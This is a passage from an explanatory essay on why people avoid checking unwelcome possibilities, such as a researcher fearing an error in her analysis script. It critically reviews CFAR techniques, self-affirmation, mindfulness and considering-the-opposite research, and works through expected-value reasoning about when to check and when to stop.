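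Isgar (2024), in *The Role of Emotional Processing Across Psychological Therapies*, updated the analysis and found larger correlations, 0.33 for the most common score and 0.34 for the highest. But the first figure falls to 0.25 without one 1983 study of 28 people, which reported a correlation of 0.89 and included therapists' ratings of the outcome. Isgar also reports that Sonderland and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.44 for depression, using several measures of experiencing.

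There is less independent evidence than you might expect from the number of papers. Of the 30 studies that Isgar reviewed, 19 used overlapping data, and 11 of those drew on the same two Canadian projects on depression, which had 74 clients between them. He rated only two of the 30 as strong. Studies are small partly because scoring is slow. Yim and colleagues say that raters need more than 20 hours of training and about two hours to score a 50-minute session. They tested ChatGPT models from early 2025 as a replacement for human raters and found moderate agreement with expert scores.

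A correlation of 0.25 means that depth of experiencing accounts for about 6% of the differences in outcome. Yeryomenko cites estimates of around 10% for the bond between client and therapist. CFAR says Gendlin considered the hesitant way of talking more important than the type of therapy, the size of the problem or the therapist's skill, but these figures don't support a claim that strong. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since clients who are already recovering may find it easier to talk about their feelings.

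The bigger problem for the tutoring researcher is that none of these results shows that clients' beliefs became more accurate. Most of the studies measured outcomes with symptom questionnaires, often the Beck Depression Inventory. A client could progress from stage 2 to stage 6 while reaching the vivid, moving and false conclusion that her mother never loved her. Raters would score her highly, and she might well feel less depressed. The scale they use also measures how people talk, whether or not they have ever followed the steps of Focusing. CFAR rates its Focusing class "firm", a rating it reserves for material that research directly supports. That rating is generous even for Focusing as therapy, and none of this evidence justifies it for using Focusing to find out whether a script counts children twice.

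### When the task itself is unpleasant

Sometimes people avoid a question because they dislike the work of answering it. Aversion Factoring, which Andrew Critch developed for his own use, is a technique for dealing with unpleasant activities. *Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021) describes the version CFAR taught. People choose an activity that seems worth doing and check what they would gain from it. They then break their dislike into specific parts, draw a diagram of how the parts connect, and deal with each one separately. Someone who says "I hate running" might find that they dislike aching knees, hot pavements and strangers watching, but don't mind the sweat or the burning muscles.

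Critch wanted to climb trees for exercise on his way to work, but he found himself avoiding it. He first noticed that he was afraid of falling. Then he asked himself whether he would be fully enthusiastic if there were crash pads under every tree. He wouldn't, because he also disliked meeting people afterwards in dirty clothes. He started climbing around the trunk close to the ground, practised falling, and bought dark jeans, but he still climbed less than he expected. By paying attention during a climb, he found that he disliked having sap on his hands until he could wash them. Minding this seemed pointless, so he held his hands in mud for ten minutes, until the unpleasantness fell from three out of ten to two. He did the same with sap the next day, and soon sap hardly bothered him.

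The crash-pad question is the most useful part for the researcher. She can ask whether she would happily open the script if she knew that an error would have no consequences. If she still wouldn't, part of her reluctance must have another source. Perhaps the script is 900 lines long and she wrote it in a programming language she has half forgotten. She can solve that by asking her colleague to sit with her, without exploring her feelings about the schools.

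The mud example calls for more caution. Critch got used to a sensation that carried no information he needed, but if the researcher got used to the thought of an unopened script in the same way, she would feel better without learning anything. Sabien does tell readers to ask whether an aversion protects them, and says it would be a bad idea to get comfortable standing inches from motorway traffic. He describes the technique as anecdotally strong, meaning that CFAR refined it with participants' feedback but little or no formal research supports it. The research he cites shows that exposure and cognitive therapy help people with anxiety disorders, but those treatments are only loosely related to the technique.

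### Should people force themselves to look?

Salamon used to disapprove of her flinches and assume they had no useful purpose, so she would grit her teeth and think about the painful thing. She now thinks it works better to ask first what the flinch is for. One commenter on her essay agreed, saying that no habit that depends on gritting your teeth will last. Gritting your teeth may also create an ugh field.

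Another commenter replied that people still need practice at facing painful truths. Someone may find errors in their paperwork, decide they don't need to redo it, and then think less of themselves for leaving it wrong. Separating the questions doesn't remove this pain, because it comes from an accurate judgment. The same is true if the researcher finds that she told her colleague "I checked that" when she hadn't.

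CFAR has taught both approaches. Sabien's handbook includes a short technique called "mundanification", in which a person faces the worst outcome and imagines in concrete detail what life would be like afterwards.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Salamon also looks in the end, usually a few minutes later. But she says she can generally finish her procedure "in finite time" now that she has enough skill at introspection. A beginner might not be able to, and could spend three evenings exploring her feelings about a one-hour check as a way of avoiding it. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches in an experiment. Until someone does, it makes sense for the researcher to just open the script if she can, and to save the button for the times when she can't.

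### When the feared consequence is real

Salamon's story is an easy case because one misspelling has almost no bearing on a child's future as a writer. Commenters raised harder ones. One had lost his religion, and had known beforehand that he would also lose most of his social life, the respect of most people who knew him, and much of his way of life. "Those consequences simply could not be prevented," he wrote. His prediction was correct and didn't come from confusing two questions.

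Even so, the two questions remain separate in one respect, because what a person would lose by leaving a religion is no evidence that it is true. In a milder example from CFAR, Parker is an atheist who has found friends and purpose in a local worship group and avoids a sibling's questions about it. Parker seems to be treating "is Christianity true?" and "can I belong here?" as one question. Some groups would welcome a doubter, and Parker could ask whether this one would. The commenter's community apparently wouldn't, so the third step of Salamon's procedure would have given him a short list. People in that position need a line of retreat more than they need help separating the two questions.

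Another commenter asked how a founder who doesn't want to hear about a fatal flaw in her startup could separate the flaw from its consequence, since a fatal flaw would surely mean she shouldn't put all her effort into the company. He suggested that people might let themselves believe "I should not smoke" and keep smoking, because then they would have less reason to avoid the evidence. Someone replied that this would teach people to ignore their own conclusions, and proposed three separate beliefs instead: smoking is bad for my health, smoking is worth it to me overall, and I should do what is worth it overall. A smoker can then accept the first while reconsidering the second.

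The reply is better than the suggestion because it keeps the link between belief and action intact. It also shows that separating the questions doesn't guarantee the comfortable answer, since a smoker who honestly accepts the first belief may find that the second no longer holds.

### Buckets or chains

Several commenters thought the bucket was the wrong picture. One preferred a chain in which "I spelled it wrong" leads to "I can't write", which leads to "I can't be a writer". Sally could test each link, and a chain shows which belief threatens which, while a bucket only shows that they are mixed together. Another commenter put the same idea as a logical argument, in a summary that CFAR later added to its chapter. If misspelling the word means she can't be a writer, and she can be a writer, then she didn't misspell it. The argument is valid but its first premise is false, and Sally denies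 the spelling mistake instead of rejecting that premise.

A chain also lets people estimate how likely a feared outcome is. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that an error would change her figures enough to need a correction, and a 10% chance that a correction would lose her the grant. The chance that an error would lose her the grant this way is then 5%. When she first felt the jolt, the error and the loss of the grant probably seemed like the same event.

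One reader defended the bucket metaphor by pointing out that the child may not know there are three questions. She can't examine the links of a chain until she notices them. So the bucket may better describe her state while she is in the closet, and the chain may be more useful after she leaves it.

People can also have too many buckets. CFAR imagines Sally putting every criticism in its own bucket, so that she never sees a pattern and never improves. It also describes a workshop graduate who had dozens of separate memories of compliments but no overall sense of whether people liked them. Collecting these memories under one question improved the graduate's mood and self-esteem. Someone with a motive can also split questions to rationalize. If the researcher finds errors in five scripts and decides each time that the latest one is no evidence about her ability as a researcher, she is misusing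 a method meant to help her look at the facts.

Salamon's own view has also shifted. Her essay presented flinching as a way to protect one's other beliefs from a worse mistake. One commenter objected that a flinch could serve any number of goals, and another suggested that "internal conflation", or running separate things together in one's mind, better described the cause. Some years later Salamon agreed that this would have made a better title. The newer explanation assumes less, because it requires only that Sally had confused spelling with her future, not that some part of her mind was wisely protecting her ambition. It is also easier to reconcile with Mijic's idea of a conditioned reflex, since a child who has come to feel that every correction is a verdict on her future could learn to flinch at the sight of red ink.

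## Making the unwelcome possibility easier to consider

People whose fears are realistic, like the man who lost his religion, can still make a conclusion less frightening by working out how they would live with it. In his 2008 essay *Leave a Line of Retreat*, Yudkowsky called such a plan a *line of retreat*, after Sun Tzu's advice to leave a surrounded enemy a way out.

### Planning for the answer before judging it

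Yudkowsky's example is a person who may lose their job in next month's layoffs. They first calculate how long their savings would last, check the local job market and decide what they would do next. They then estimate how likely they are to be laid off. He hopes that imagining an uncomfortable situation takes less courage than asking how likely it is, and that imagining it first makes the question easier to ask.

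While planning, people accept the conclusion as a premise without arguing. This is harder than it sounds because the natural impulse is to think of reasons it can't be true. Making a plan doesn't mean admitting that the conclusion is probably true, and Yudkowsky makes such plans for ideas he still thinks are false.

The tutoring researcher might write:

*Suppose the script does count some children twice.*

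- Tonight I save a copy, remove the duplicates and run the analysis again.
- Tomorrow I tell my colleague he was right and send him the corrected data, before he builds anything more on the old file. I ring my co-author the same day.
- If the figures change noticeably, I write to the journal. The letter begins, "We have found an error in how our analysis counted participants."
- I send the new result to the schools. If the tutoring didn't work, I phone the head teacher who gave up the music lessons and tell her so.
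- If I lose the grant, my salary is safe until June. Two other funders have deadlines in March, and I could take on some teaching.
- I will feel awful for a few weeks, and my sister will hear a lot about it.

She can change any of this later, but it matters that she has kept thinking past "there may be an error". She used to stop there, much as Huys's volunteers stopped at a large loss.

Nobody seems to have tested this technique in an experiment, but Yudkowsky describes one case from his own life. In his late teens he had reasons for not working on how to make artificial intelligence moral. By 2000 he was working on the problem full time, though in 2001 he still treated it as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". He hadn't yet admitted that his earlier view was wrong, but he had something to do if it was. He later gave up that view, as the theory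 predicts, but he told the story years afterwards, when he already believed the theory.

A reader of a LessWrong rerun of the essay objected that asking people to visualize another reality isn't a good argument for anything. That is true, and it would be a problem if the visualizing itself changed people's minds. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and they became more likely to expect the winner they had imagined. This counts against Yudkowsky's claim that picturing a feared world does no harm if that world isn't real. The researcher could also become a little too sure of the error by picturing it so clearly. She can correct for this by writing an equally detailed plan for the other answer, in which the script is fine, she has lost an hour, and she thanks her colleague for asking.

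Yudkowsky also reassures readers that people get over things, citing people who become quadriplegic and are less sad six months later than they expected. People do often overestimate how long they will be unhappy, but Richard Lucas found in 2007 that people who became disabled were, on average, lastingly less satisfied with their lives. A plan for coping with the unwelcome possibility should therefore allow for some lasting unhappiness.

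Sometimes a person has no good retreat. One commenter on the original essay pointed out that in some places, a Muslim who accurately pictured becoming an atheist would be picturing their own execution for apostasy. Such a person might plan to tell nobody, which would still let them consider the question in private.

### Finding a comfort that is true

Julia Galef once spent a week justifying something inconsiderate she had done to a friend. Sometimes she told herself that the friend probably hadn't noticed, and sometimes that the friend had probably forgiven her already. Then she asked herself how she would apologise if she had to. She soon had a rough apology she could bear to make, and realised she expected her friend to appreciate it. When she returned to whether she *should* apologise, the answer was clearly yes.

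Galef (2021) uses this story to recommend a quicker version of the line of retreat in *3 healthier ways to cope with criticism, disappointment and defeat*, an excerpt from her book *The Scout Mindset*. A single sentence such as "Here's how I would explain the failure to my team" can be enough to weaken the urge to deny the failure. Yudkowsky wants people to visualize every step, but it seems sensible to start with one sentence and write more only if the dread remains.

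Unlike the researcher, Galef was deciding what to do. Her plan properly affected her answer, because an apology is a better idea if it would be easy to make and welcome to receive. The researcher is trying to find out whether the script counts children twice, and an easy correction doesn't make that any more likely.

Galef argues more broadly that people who feel bad tend to seize the first halfway plausible comforting thought, when a little more searching would usually turn up a true one. Some comforts, like taking a deep breath and counting to ten, don't require believing anything. She quotes Darwin, who said that when critics attacked him or he found he had blundered, he told himself hundreds of times that he had "worked as hard and as well as I could". The researcher can't honestly tell herself this, because she never checked for duplicates. But she could remind herself that she has corrected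 errors in two other scripts and still has a career.

Galef also suggests changing what one takes pride in. Her friend Jon, who co-founded a software company, noticed that he felt disappointed when he interviewed talented engineers and looked for excuses to reject them. He had always prided himself on being the best programmer in the room. He decided to pride himself on judging talent well instead, which made him better at hiring. Similarly, the researcher could take pride in finding her own mistakes. But this gives her a new stake in the answer, and if she becomes too fond of confessing errors, she may start to see errors that aren't there.

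### Self-affirmation

Psychologists have also studied a kind of comfort that doesn't mention the threat. According to Claude Steele's 1988 theory of *self-affirmation*, people want to see themselves as good and capable overall. They resist information that threatens this view, but they can tolerate a threat in one area if they have just been thinking about their worth in another. *Can Self-affirmation Encourage HIV-Prevention* gives the example of a smoker, who should have less need to play down the risk of cancer after thinking about being a good parent.

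Harris and Epton (2010) describe a typical experiment. One group writes about a value that matters to them, while a control group does not. Everyone then reads the same health warning, such as one about heavy drinking, and says how far they accept it and whether they intend to change.

The experiments most relevant to the researcher measured whether people would look at possibly unwelcome information at all. In *Reducing Information Avoidance Through Affirmation*, Howell and Shepperd asked people to complete an online risk calculator for a disease they didn't know was made up, then let them choose whether to see their result. Each of the three studies had about 100 students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-affirmation May Break Down Resistance to Medical Screening*. All the students wrote about a trait they valued, such as honesty or compassion, and how either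 they or a friend had shown it. Those who wrote about themselves were less likely to refuse their result. People are usually more reluctant to learn a result that might oblige them to do something unpleasant, but this self-affirmation removed the extra reluctance.

These are encouraging results from small groups, and the average effect across many studies is modest. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015) combined 144 tests:

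| Outcome | Tests | People | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting the message | 34 | 3,433 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Intending to change | 64 | 5,564 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Changing behaviour | 46 | 2,715 | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.44 |

An effect of 0.17 means that the average person who wrote about a value was more accepting of the message than about 57% of the control group. An experiment would need roughly 540 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The tests of acceptance had about 100 people each, or 50 per group. If researchers tended to publish the tests that worked, the true average effect is even smaller.

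Oddly, behaviour also changed more than intentions did. A second meta-analysis, *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* (2015), found that studies with larger effects on intentions didn't have larger effects on behaviour. If affirmation does change what people do, it may not work by making them accept the message.

The results in politics are worse. Eight research teams pooled 11 experiments on outcomes such as conspiracy beliefs, false beliefs about facts, and dislike of the other party. In theory, affirmation should help most when a topic threatens someone's identity, as it might for a strong partisan. On outcomes scaled from 0 to 1, the additional effect on such people was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.006. Some of the experiments may not have threatened anyone enough, and most tried new outcomes rather than exactly repeating earlier studies. Still,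 the earlier political studies that found benefits were mostly small. Large attempts to replicate self-affirmation's effect on school grades have also given mixed results.

*Reconceptualizing Self-Affirmation With the Trigger and Channel Framework* (2019) suggests why the effects vary so much. Affirmation may change behaviour when people feel threatened, have the means to change, and affirm themselves at the right time. This is plausible, but such conditions are easier to find after some experiments have failed. The researcher meets all three if, for example, she writes about her friendships for ten minutes and then opens the script straight away.

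Howell and Shepperd also tried a method that doesn't rely on comforting people. In *Reducing Health-Information Avoidance Through Contemplation*, people who first listed and rated their reasons for seeking or avoiding a result were more likely to ask for their risk of heart disease. The researcher could do the same in five minutes, and some of her reasons for avoiding the script would probably look weak once she had written them down.

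### Calming the body and naming the feeling

CFAR's "Againstness" class taught people to check their bodies for signs of stress and to reduce that stress by copying the posture and breathing of a relaxed person. The researcher would uncurl her shoulders, breathe slowly and deeply, and pay attention to her feet on the floor. The idea is that calming the body also calms the mind, which makes it possible to think about consequences again.

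Slow breathing probably calms people a little. Fincham and colleagues (2023) combined 12 trials of breathing exercises, with 785 people in total, and found that the exercises lowered reported stress by about 0.35 standard deviations. The evidence about posture and expression is weaker. CFAR's reading list included a 1988 study in which people found cartoons funnier when they held a pen in their teeth, which forces a smile. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated that study and found no effect. None of this research shows that calmer people judge unwelcome evidence more accurately. The best evidence that they do comes from the experiment in which a sedative reduced students' change of opinion after they wrote an essay, and larger studies have since cast doubt on that kind of experiment.

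*Affect labelling* means putting a feeling into words, such as "I'm scared". In 2007 Matthew Lieberman and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 people as they looked at photographs of emotional faces. The amygdala responded less when participants chose a word for the emotion than when they chose a name that matched the sex of the person pictured. But the participants were labelling someone else's emotion, and activity in the amygdala is a poor guide to what a person feels.

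In a 2012 experiment, Kircanski, Lieberman and Craske had 88 people who feared spiders approach a live tarantula. Some described their fear aloud as they did so, while others tried to think of the spider as harmless, talked about something else, or said nothing. A week later, the people who had described their fear showed smaller skin conductance responses to a spider than the other groups, though they didn't report feeling less afraid.

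Naming a feeling can also make it harder to change. Nook, Satpute and Ochsner (2021) showed people upsetting pictures and asked some of them to think about each picture in a less upsetting way. Those who first named their emotion ended up feeling worse than those who didn't. Naming may fix an interpretation in place before people have tried to change it. If so, the researcher might do better to write her plan first and name the feeling only if it is still there.

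### Mindfulness

*Mindfulness* meditation trains people to pay attention to the present moment, including their own thoughts and feelings, without judging it. In *Mindfulness reduces information avoidance*, Ash, Sgroi and colleagues (2023) tested whether this training makes people more willing to learn things that might worry them. They randomly assigned 261 people in Britain who didn't meditate to guided meditation or relaxing music, both introduced by the same instructor, for 15 minutes a day over 14 days. Afterwards, participants read 13 imaginary situations and said how much they would want to know the potentially upsetting information in each.

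Among the 226 people in the analysis, those who had meditated were about 0.25 standard deviations more willing to know. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.5. If meditation did nothing, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold. All the questions were hypothetical, and the difference came from those about money and personal matters, not those about health. The abstract of the earlier working paper called the effect "statistically significant", but the published abstract doesn't.

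Meditation and music reduced stress equally, so if meditation did make people more willing to know, it can't have been just by relaxing them. The meditators also scored higher on a measure of not reacting to distressing thoughts and feelings. This is a more likely explanation, because someone who can feel distress without having to get rid of it has less reason to avoid upsetting information.

A newer trial by Gu, Qian and Zhuo, *Mindfulness Intervention for Health Information Avoidance in Older Adults* (2025), adds little. It followed 94 older people, about half of whom had four weeks of meditation training. The training didn't significantly reduce *cyberchondria* (anxiously and repeatedly searching for health information online). Among more mindful people, cyberchondria was less strongly related to avoiding health information. The researchers treat this as a success, but they don't report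 that the training reduced avoidance overall.

Two weeks of meditation at 15 minutes a day takes three and a half hours, while the researcher's check would take about an hour. Mindfulness makes more sense as a habit for someone who often has this problem than as preparation for opening one script.

### Does comfort blunt a useful alarm?

The jolt was useful because it gave the researcher a reason to check, and any method that softens it might remove that reason. Garrett's experiment gives this worry some support. People who were nervous about a speech took in bad news better than people who were relaxed, so calming the nervous people might have made them more complacent.

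Self-affirmation, at least, doesn't seem to reduce everyone's worry. In one experiment, people read about how much tuna is safe to eat. Affirmation made those within the limit less concerned and those over it more concerned. Harris and Napper (2005) found a similar pattern with a message linking alcohol to breast cancer. Affirmed women's sense of their own risk depended more closely on whether they drank over the limit. This pattern is desirable, since people who are at risk should worry more and other people less. *Self-affirmation before exposure to health communications promotes intentions and health behavior change* (Van Koningsbruggen, Harris and colleagues) reports that affirmation worked by making women expect more regret if they ignored the advice.

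People can be open to a message without agreeing with it. *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents* argues that openness can even make teenagers harder to persuade, and points out that health advice may describe an ideal with little thought for whether people will find it reasonable. A less defensive reader may have good reasons to reject an unreasonable demand.

It is less clear that affirmation helps people tell good arguments from bad ones. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023) had 303 people write about either their most important value or drinks they liked and disliked. Small groups then watched eight arguments for keeping English tuition fees, four strong and four weak, and debated them. Those who wrote about a value debated more humbly (by 0.27 standard deviations), making more remarks like "okay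 but" and fewer like "obviously", but were no better at telling the strong arguments from the weak ones. An earlier study did find an improvement, but only among people who thought the issue was very important. Hanel's affirmed participants also felt slightly more scared, sad and vulnerable than the others, so the exercise isn't reliably comforting.

The researcher can write down what alarmed her before she tries to calm down. With her note from lunch in front of her, she can breathe slowly for five minutes and still remember why she needs to check. Calming down becomes a problem if she takes feeling calm to mean that she has checked and found nothing wrong.

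### When a coping thought is a rationalization

Galef warns that comforting thoughts can also be rationalizations. She suggests looking for silver linings, such as the credit people earn by conceding an argument, but says the aim isn't to persuade oneself that the misfortune is good. Some writers in the same community distrust even that much comfort and advise picturing the worst outcome in full detail, without any story about how one would cope. This avoids false comfort, but it would suit people who are merely evasive much better than people who panic easily.

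She can test a comforting thought by putting "If the script is wrong" in front of it, and then "If the script is right". An honest comfort is either true in both cases or describes only what she would do in one of them, without assuming which case she is in.

| Thought | Does it take a side? | Other problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Two referees passed the paper." | Yes | It belongs with the evidence, where she can weigh it |
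| "I checked it as well as anyone could." | Yes | It isn't true |
| "Duplicates hardly ever change a result." | Not on whether there is an error | It claims to know what only the new analysis can show |
| "The schools would have bought some other programme anyway." | No | She has no idea whether they would have |
| "If it's wrong, I can publish a correction." | No | None, if she would really do it |
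| A slow breath | No | None, unless she stops there |

The two thoughts about duplicates and the schools show that staying neutral about the script isn't enough. Both make the error seem less important, and she hasn't checked either. If she relied on them, she could accept that the script is wrong and still avoid finding out whether the tutoring worked.

A true thought can also become a way to avoid checking, just as a false one can. "I can publish a correction" is honest when she first thinks it. If she is still repeating it three weeks later and hasn't opened the script, it has become an excuse for waiting. She can guard against this by ending the plan with a time to open the script, such as nine o'clock tomorrow, and by asking her colleague to sit with her then.

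## Re-examining the question and deciding when to stop

When the tutoring researcher opens the script at nine the next morning, she is still hoping to find no problems, and that hope could bias her judgment. She might read an awkward line generously, or close the file at the first sign that all is well. Promising herself to be fair probably won't prevent this.

### Considering the opposite

In the 1979 death penalty experiment, supporters and opponents each thought the study that agreed with them was better done. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried two ways of correcting this in *Considering the opposite*, which Stafford (2017) describes in *How to overcome bias*. They asked some people to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror weighing all the evidence. They told the others, without mentioning fairness, to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated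 the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

The people who tried to be fair were just as biased as those in the original experiment. Those who considered the opposite didn't rate the studies they agreed with more highly than the ones they disagreed with, and their views didn't become more extreme. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, also found that considering the opposite worked better than trying to be fair.

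Stafford goes a little too far in taking this as a sign that people want the truth and only lack a method. An appeal to fairness could also fail because people think they are already being fair, as most of Pronin's students did. And a method can correct a judgment even when a wish has influenced it. If you hope a sofa will fit through the door, a tape measure will correct your guess even if hope affected it.

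The instruction can also be too strict, since people who rate a study exactly as they would have if it had found the opposite ignore any good reasons they had to find its result surprising. The problem may also be smaller than the original experiment suggested. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) found that people do move from a moderate view to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

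In *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, Axt and To (2024) review later studies and call the strategy widely successful. For example, it has reduced overconfidence about trivia and the feeling of having known a result all along. They suggest it may work because people split the difference between two answers, become less certain and retreat to the middle, or judge each outcome by how easily they can imagine it. If either of the first two explanations is right, the exercise will help people who are too sure but harm those who are sure for good reasons.

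The effects can also be modest. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), people rated a supplier after seeing a high score for its past performance. Considering the opposite lowered their stated chance of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%, but made no clear difference to their ratings of its service. The difference in reuse is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. *Have you considered the opposite?*, an experiment with 100 police officers, reports a promising effect on the alternative hypotheses they came up with, though such hypotheses still have to be investigated.

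Considering an alternative explanation helps only if the alternative is believable. Axt and To describe a study in which people looked at data showing no link between a taste for risk and success as a firefighter, then explained why such a link might exist. Those who also explained a second possibility, such as no link, judged the data more accurately. A follow-up found no benefit when the second possibility seemed implausible.

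So the researcher should assume that the script counts some children twice and ask how that could have happened, rather than imagine that a rival tampered with her file. A child who changed schools in January might be on two registers. She hadn't thought of that, and now she knows which rows to check first.

### Tests for particular mistakes

Galef's "selective skeptic test" applies the same idea to one argument at a time. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset* (2022) describes it as asking whether you would find a piece of evidence convincing if it supported the other side. The test can reveal that you are holding unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney made a similar comparison by sending 75 journal reviewers manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results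 that contradicted their own theoretical views. Someone who reads only one version has to imagine the other to make this comparison.

The researcher can try this on the reasons she thought of that first evening. She wouldn't accept "two referees passed the paper" as proof that a rival's script was sound, because referees rarely see the script. "Another group found a similar effect" is a better reason. If the other group had found nothing, she would have worried a little about her own result, so their finding should reassure her a little.

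In the "status quo test", which Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* also lists, you ask whether you would choose your present situation if you weren't already in it. If she were submitting the paper tomorrow and her colleague made the same remark, she would check the script first. Checking is more embarrassing now that the paper is out, but the error is no less likely.

Salamon uses a different test, which the Center for Applied Rationality calls "Imagine the Revelation". She imagines that someone is about to look up the answer and notices whether her thoughts change. This reveals gaps between what people say and what they expect. The researcher might picture her colleague's laptop, with the count due to appear in ten seconds. She would be nervous either way, so she should ask what number she expects to see.

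A bet makes the question more exact. If she is 79% confident that the script is free of the error, she should be willing to risk £30 to win £10, but not £40 to win £10. Someone who says "I'm sure it's fine" but turns down the £30 bet is less sure than they say. Betting odds also help with the opposite evasion, "nobody can really know", because even a person who can't know has to choose some odds.

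One reader of the same post suggested imagining presenting your argument to a smart, critical friend. Near the end of his time as a believer, he tried to picture Yudkowsky being convinced by his arguments for religion, and couldn't. This is a good way to find weak points, but the result depends on which friend you imagine, since you can fail to picture convincing someone because they are intimidating.

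Another reader's test for excuses is to imagine that your supposed reason for doing something has changed, and see whether you would still do it. If the researcher says she has no time to check because of a deadline, she can imagine the deadline moving to next month. If she still wouldn't open the script, the deadline isn't what is stopping her.

### A table of what is true and what one believes

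The Center for Applied Rationality also recommends a table with four cells, one for each combination of what is true and what a person believes. Its example is someone deciding whether to go back for a sweater on a chilly day. Here is the researcher's version:

| | The script counts children twice | The script is fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **She believes it counts them twice** | She corrects the paper and does her next study with the right figures | She withdraws a sound result, and schools may drop a programme that works |
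| **She believes it is fine** | She builds on wrong figures, and so does her colleague, until someone else finds the error | She carries on |

The table reveals a mistake that the other tests can miss, which is comparing "there is an error" with "there is no error" as though she could choose between them. The script is already right or wrong, so she can only choose what to believe within a column, and in each column the true belief is better. Michael Smith, who taught the method, sometimes drew the two worlds first and the beliefs underneath, to stress that the world comes first.

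Yudkowsky and Salamon picture only the cell in which the comforting belief is false, which is quicker and makes sense for people who mostly lean towards comfort. Smith found after some practice that picturing all four cells helped. This seems safer for anyone who tends to assume the worst, because the top-right cell shows that a false painful belief also does damage. The table doesn't show how likely each column is. It also went badly as a classroom exercise.

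### Asking someone with no stake

People find it easier to identify other people's biases than their own, as Stafford, Holroyd and Scaife note in their advice on decision-making. The researcher's colleague is convenient to ask, but he has been reusing the data, so an error would set back his work, and he raised the problem, so he may want to be right. A statistician from another department would be better. The researcher should give the statistician the file and ask how many children are in it. Adding "I'm sure it's fine, but someone is worried" would reveal which answer the researcher hopes for.

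Many painful questions involve no documents that someone else could review. Ben Kuhn, an early employee of the mobile money company Wave, writes that when he thinks alone about an uncomfortable subject, he tends to ruminate or go round in circles, and that talking to someone else breaks the pattern. The other person doesn't need to know the answer, but he looks for someone willing to ask awkward questions who listens well enough that he doesn't dread the conversation.

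### Is the check worth two hours?

The researcher has planned about 200 hours of follow-up work on the same data. She now allows two hours for the check, double her first guess, because such jobs tend to overrun. Taking her flinch into account, she puts the chance of an error at 21%. If an error would waste all the follow-up work, the expected waste is

0.21 × 200 = 42 hours.

Without counting the flinch as evidence, the chance was 16% and the expected waste was 32 hours. The check was therefore already worth doing when her colleague finished his sentence, as it would have been at any chance above about 1%. The flinch hardly changes the decision, but it explains why she hadn't done the check or even calculated whether it was worthwhile.

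The estimate of 42 hours is too high, because an error might not matter much and a check might miss it. She earlier put the chance that an error would noticeably change her figures at 50%. If we again assume that a check misses one error in five, it saves about 0.21 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 200 ≈ 17 hours on average. This still leaves out her colleague's time and the schools' money.

She can use the same calculation to decide when to stop. Out of 100 scripts like hers, 21 would contain the error. One check would miss the error in about 4 of those and pass the 79 sound scripts, so after a clean check the chance of an error is about 4 in 83, or 5%.

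| Clean checks so far | Chance of an error | Hours another check would save, on average | Hours it would take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | 17 | 2 |
| One | 5% | 4 | 2 |
| Two | 1% | 0.8 | 2 |

She should therefore check twice and then stop. This works only if the second check could catch what the first one missed. Rereading the same lines with the same assumptions is unlikely to do that.

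### Deciding in advance what would settle it

Gathering evidence takes time and money, so people have to stop eventually, and Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* describes how what they want to be true can influence when they do. *Motivated stopping* means ending the search because the answer so far is welcome, and *motivated continuation* means prolonging it because the answer so far is unwelcome. Motivated continuation is harder to notice because it looks like diligence. For example, the researcher could spend a month on "just one more check" while her colleague goes on using the file.

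The obvious remedy is to choose the stopping point before seeing any results. Axt and To report that when people committed themselves to their criteria before a hiring task, the usual gender bias disappeared. The researcher can do something similar on half a page:

- Two rows are the same child if they have the same pupil number. A shared name isn't enough.
- I compare the rows with the school registers. The statistician then counts the children her own way, whatever I found.
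- If the published gain of 4 points changes by half a point or more, I write to the journal.
- We finish by Thursday, and I don't reopen this unless someone brings new evidence.

The second rule matters most, because it stops her from counting again only after bad news. It also protects her from a false alarm.

Suppose she finds from the counts that 38 children who changed schools in January appear twice. Without the duplicates, the gain falls from 4 points to 3.4. Her own rule requires her to write to the journal, and she already has the first sentence of the letter. The tutoring still seems to have helped, though less than she said, so the news is disappointing but not disastrous for the head teacher who gave up the music lessons. She also has one more error on her record, but she shouldn't conclude that her flinches detect errors, since the chance of finding an error was only about one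 in five.

Suppose neither count reveals a problem. The chance that the script contains this error is then about 1%, and she has spent a few hours finding that out. She thanks her colleague and starts the follow-up study. Checking was still reasonable, because she couldn't have known the result beforehand. The counts don't show that the tutoring works, since the study could have other faults, but she has no particular reason to look for them this week. In either case, she adds the result to her record of when she flinched at a criticism and whether it was right.

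### When people doubt too much

People who know something has influenced them can overcorrect. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) used a seemingly unrelated task to bring certain character traits to people's minds, then asked them to make a judgment to which those traits were relevant. The judgments normally shifted towards the traits, but they shifted away when the researchers reminded people of the first task before they made the judgment. Some well-known experiments of this type have failed to replicate, so this is only a hint. Still, someone who has read a lot about wishful thinking could plausibly start to lean towards whichever answer is more painful.

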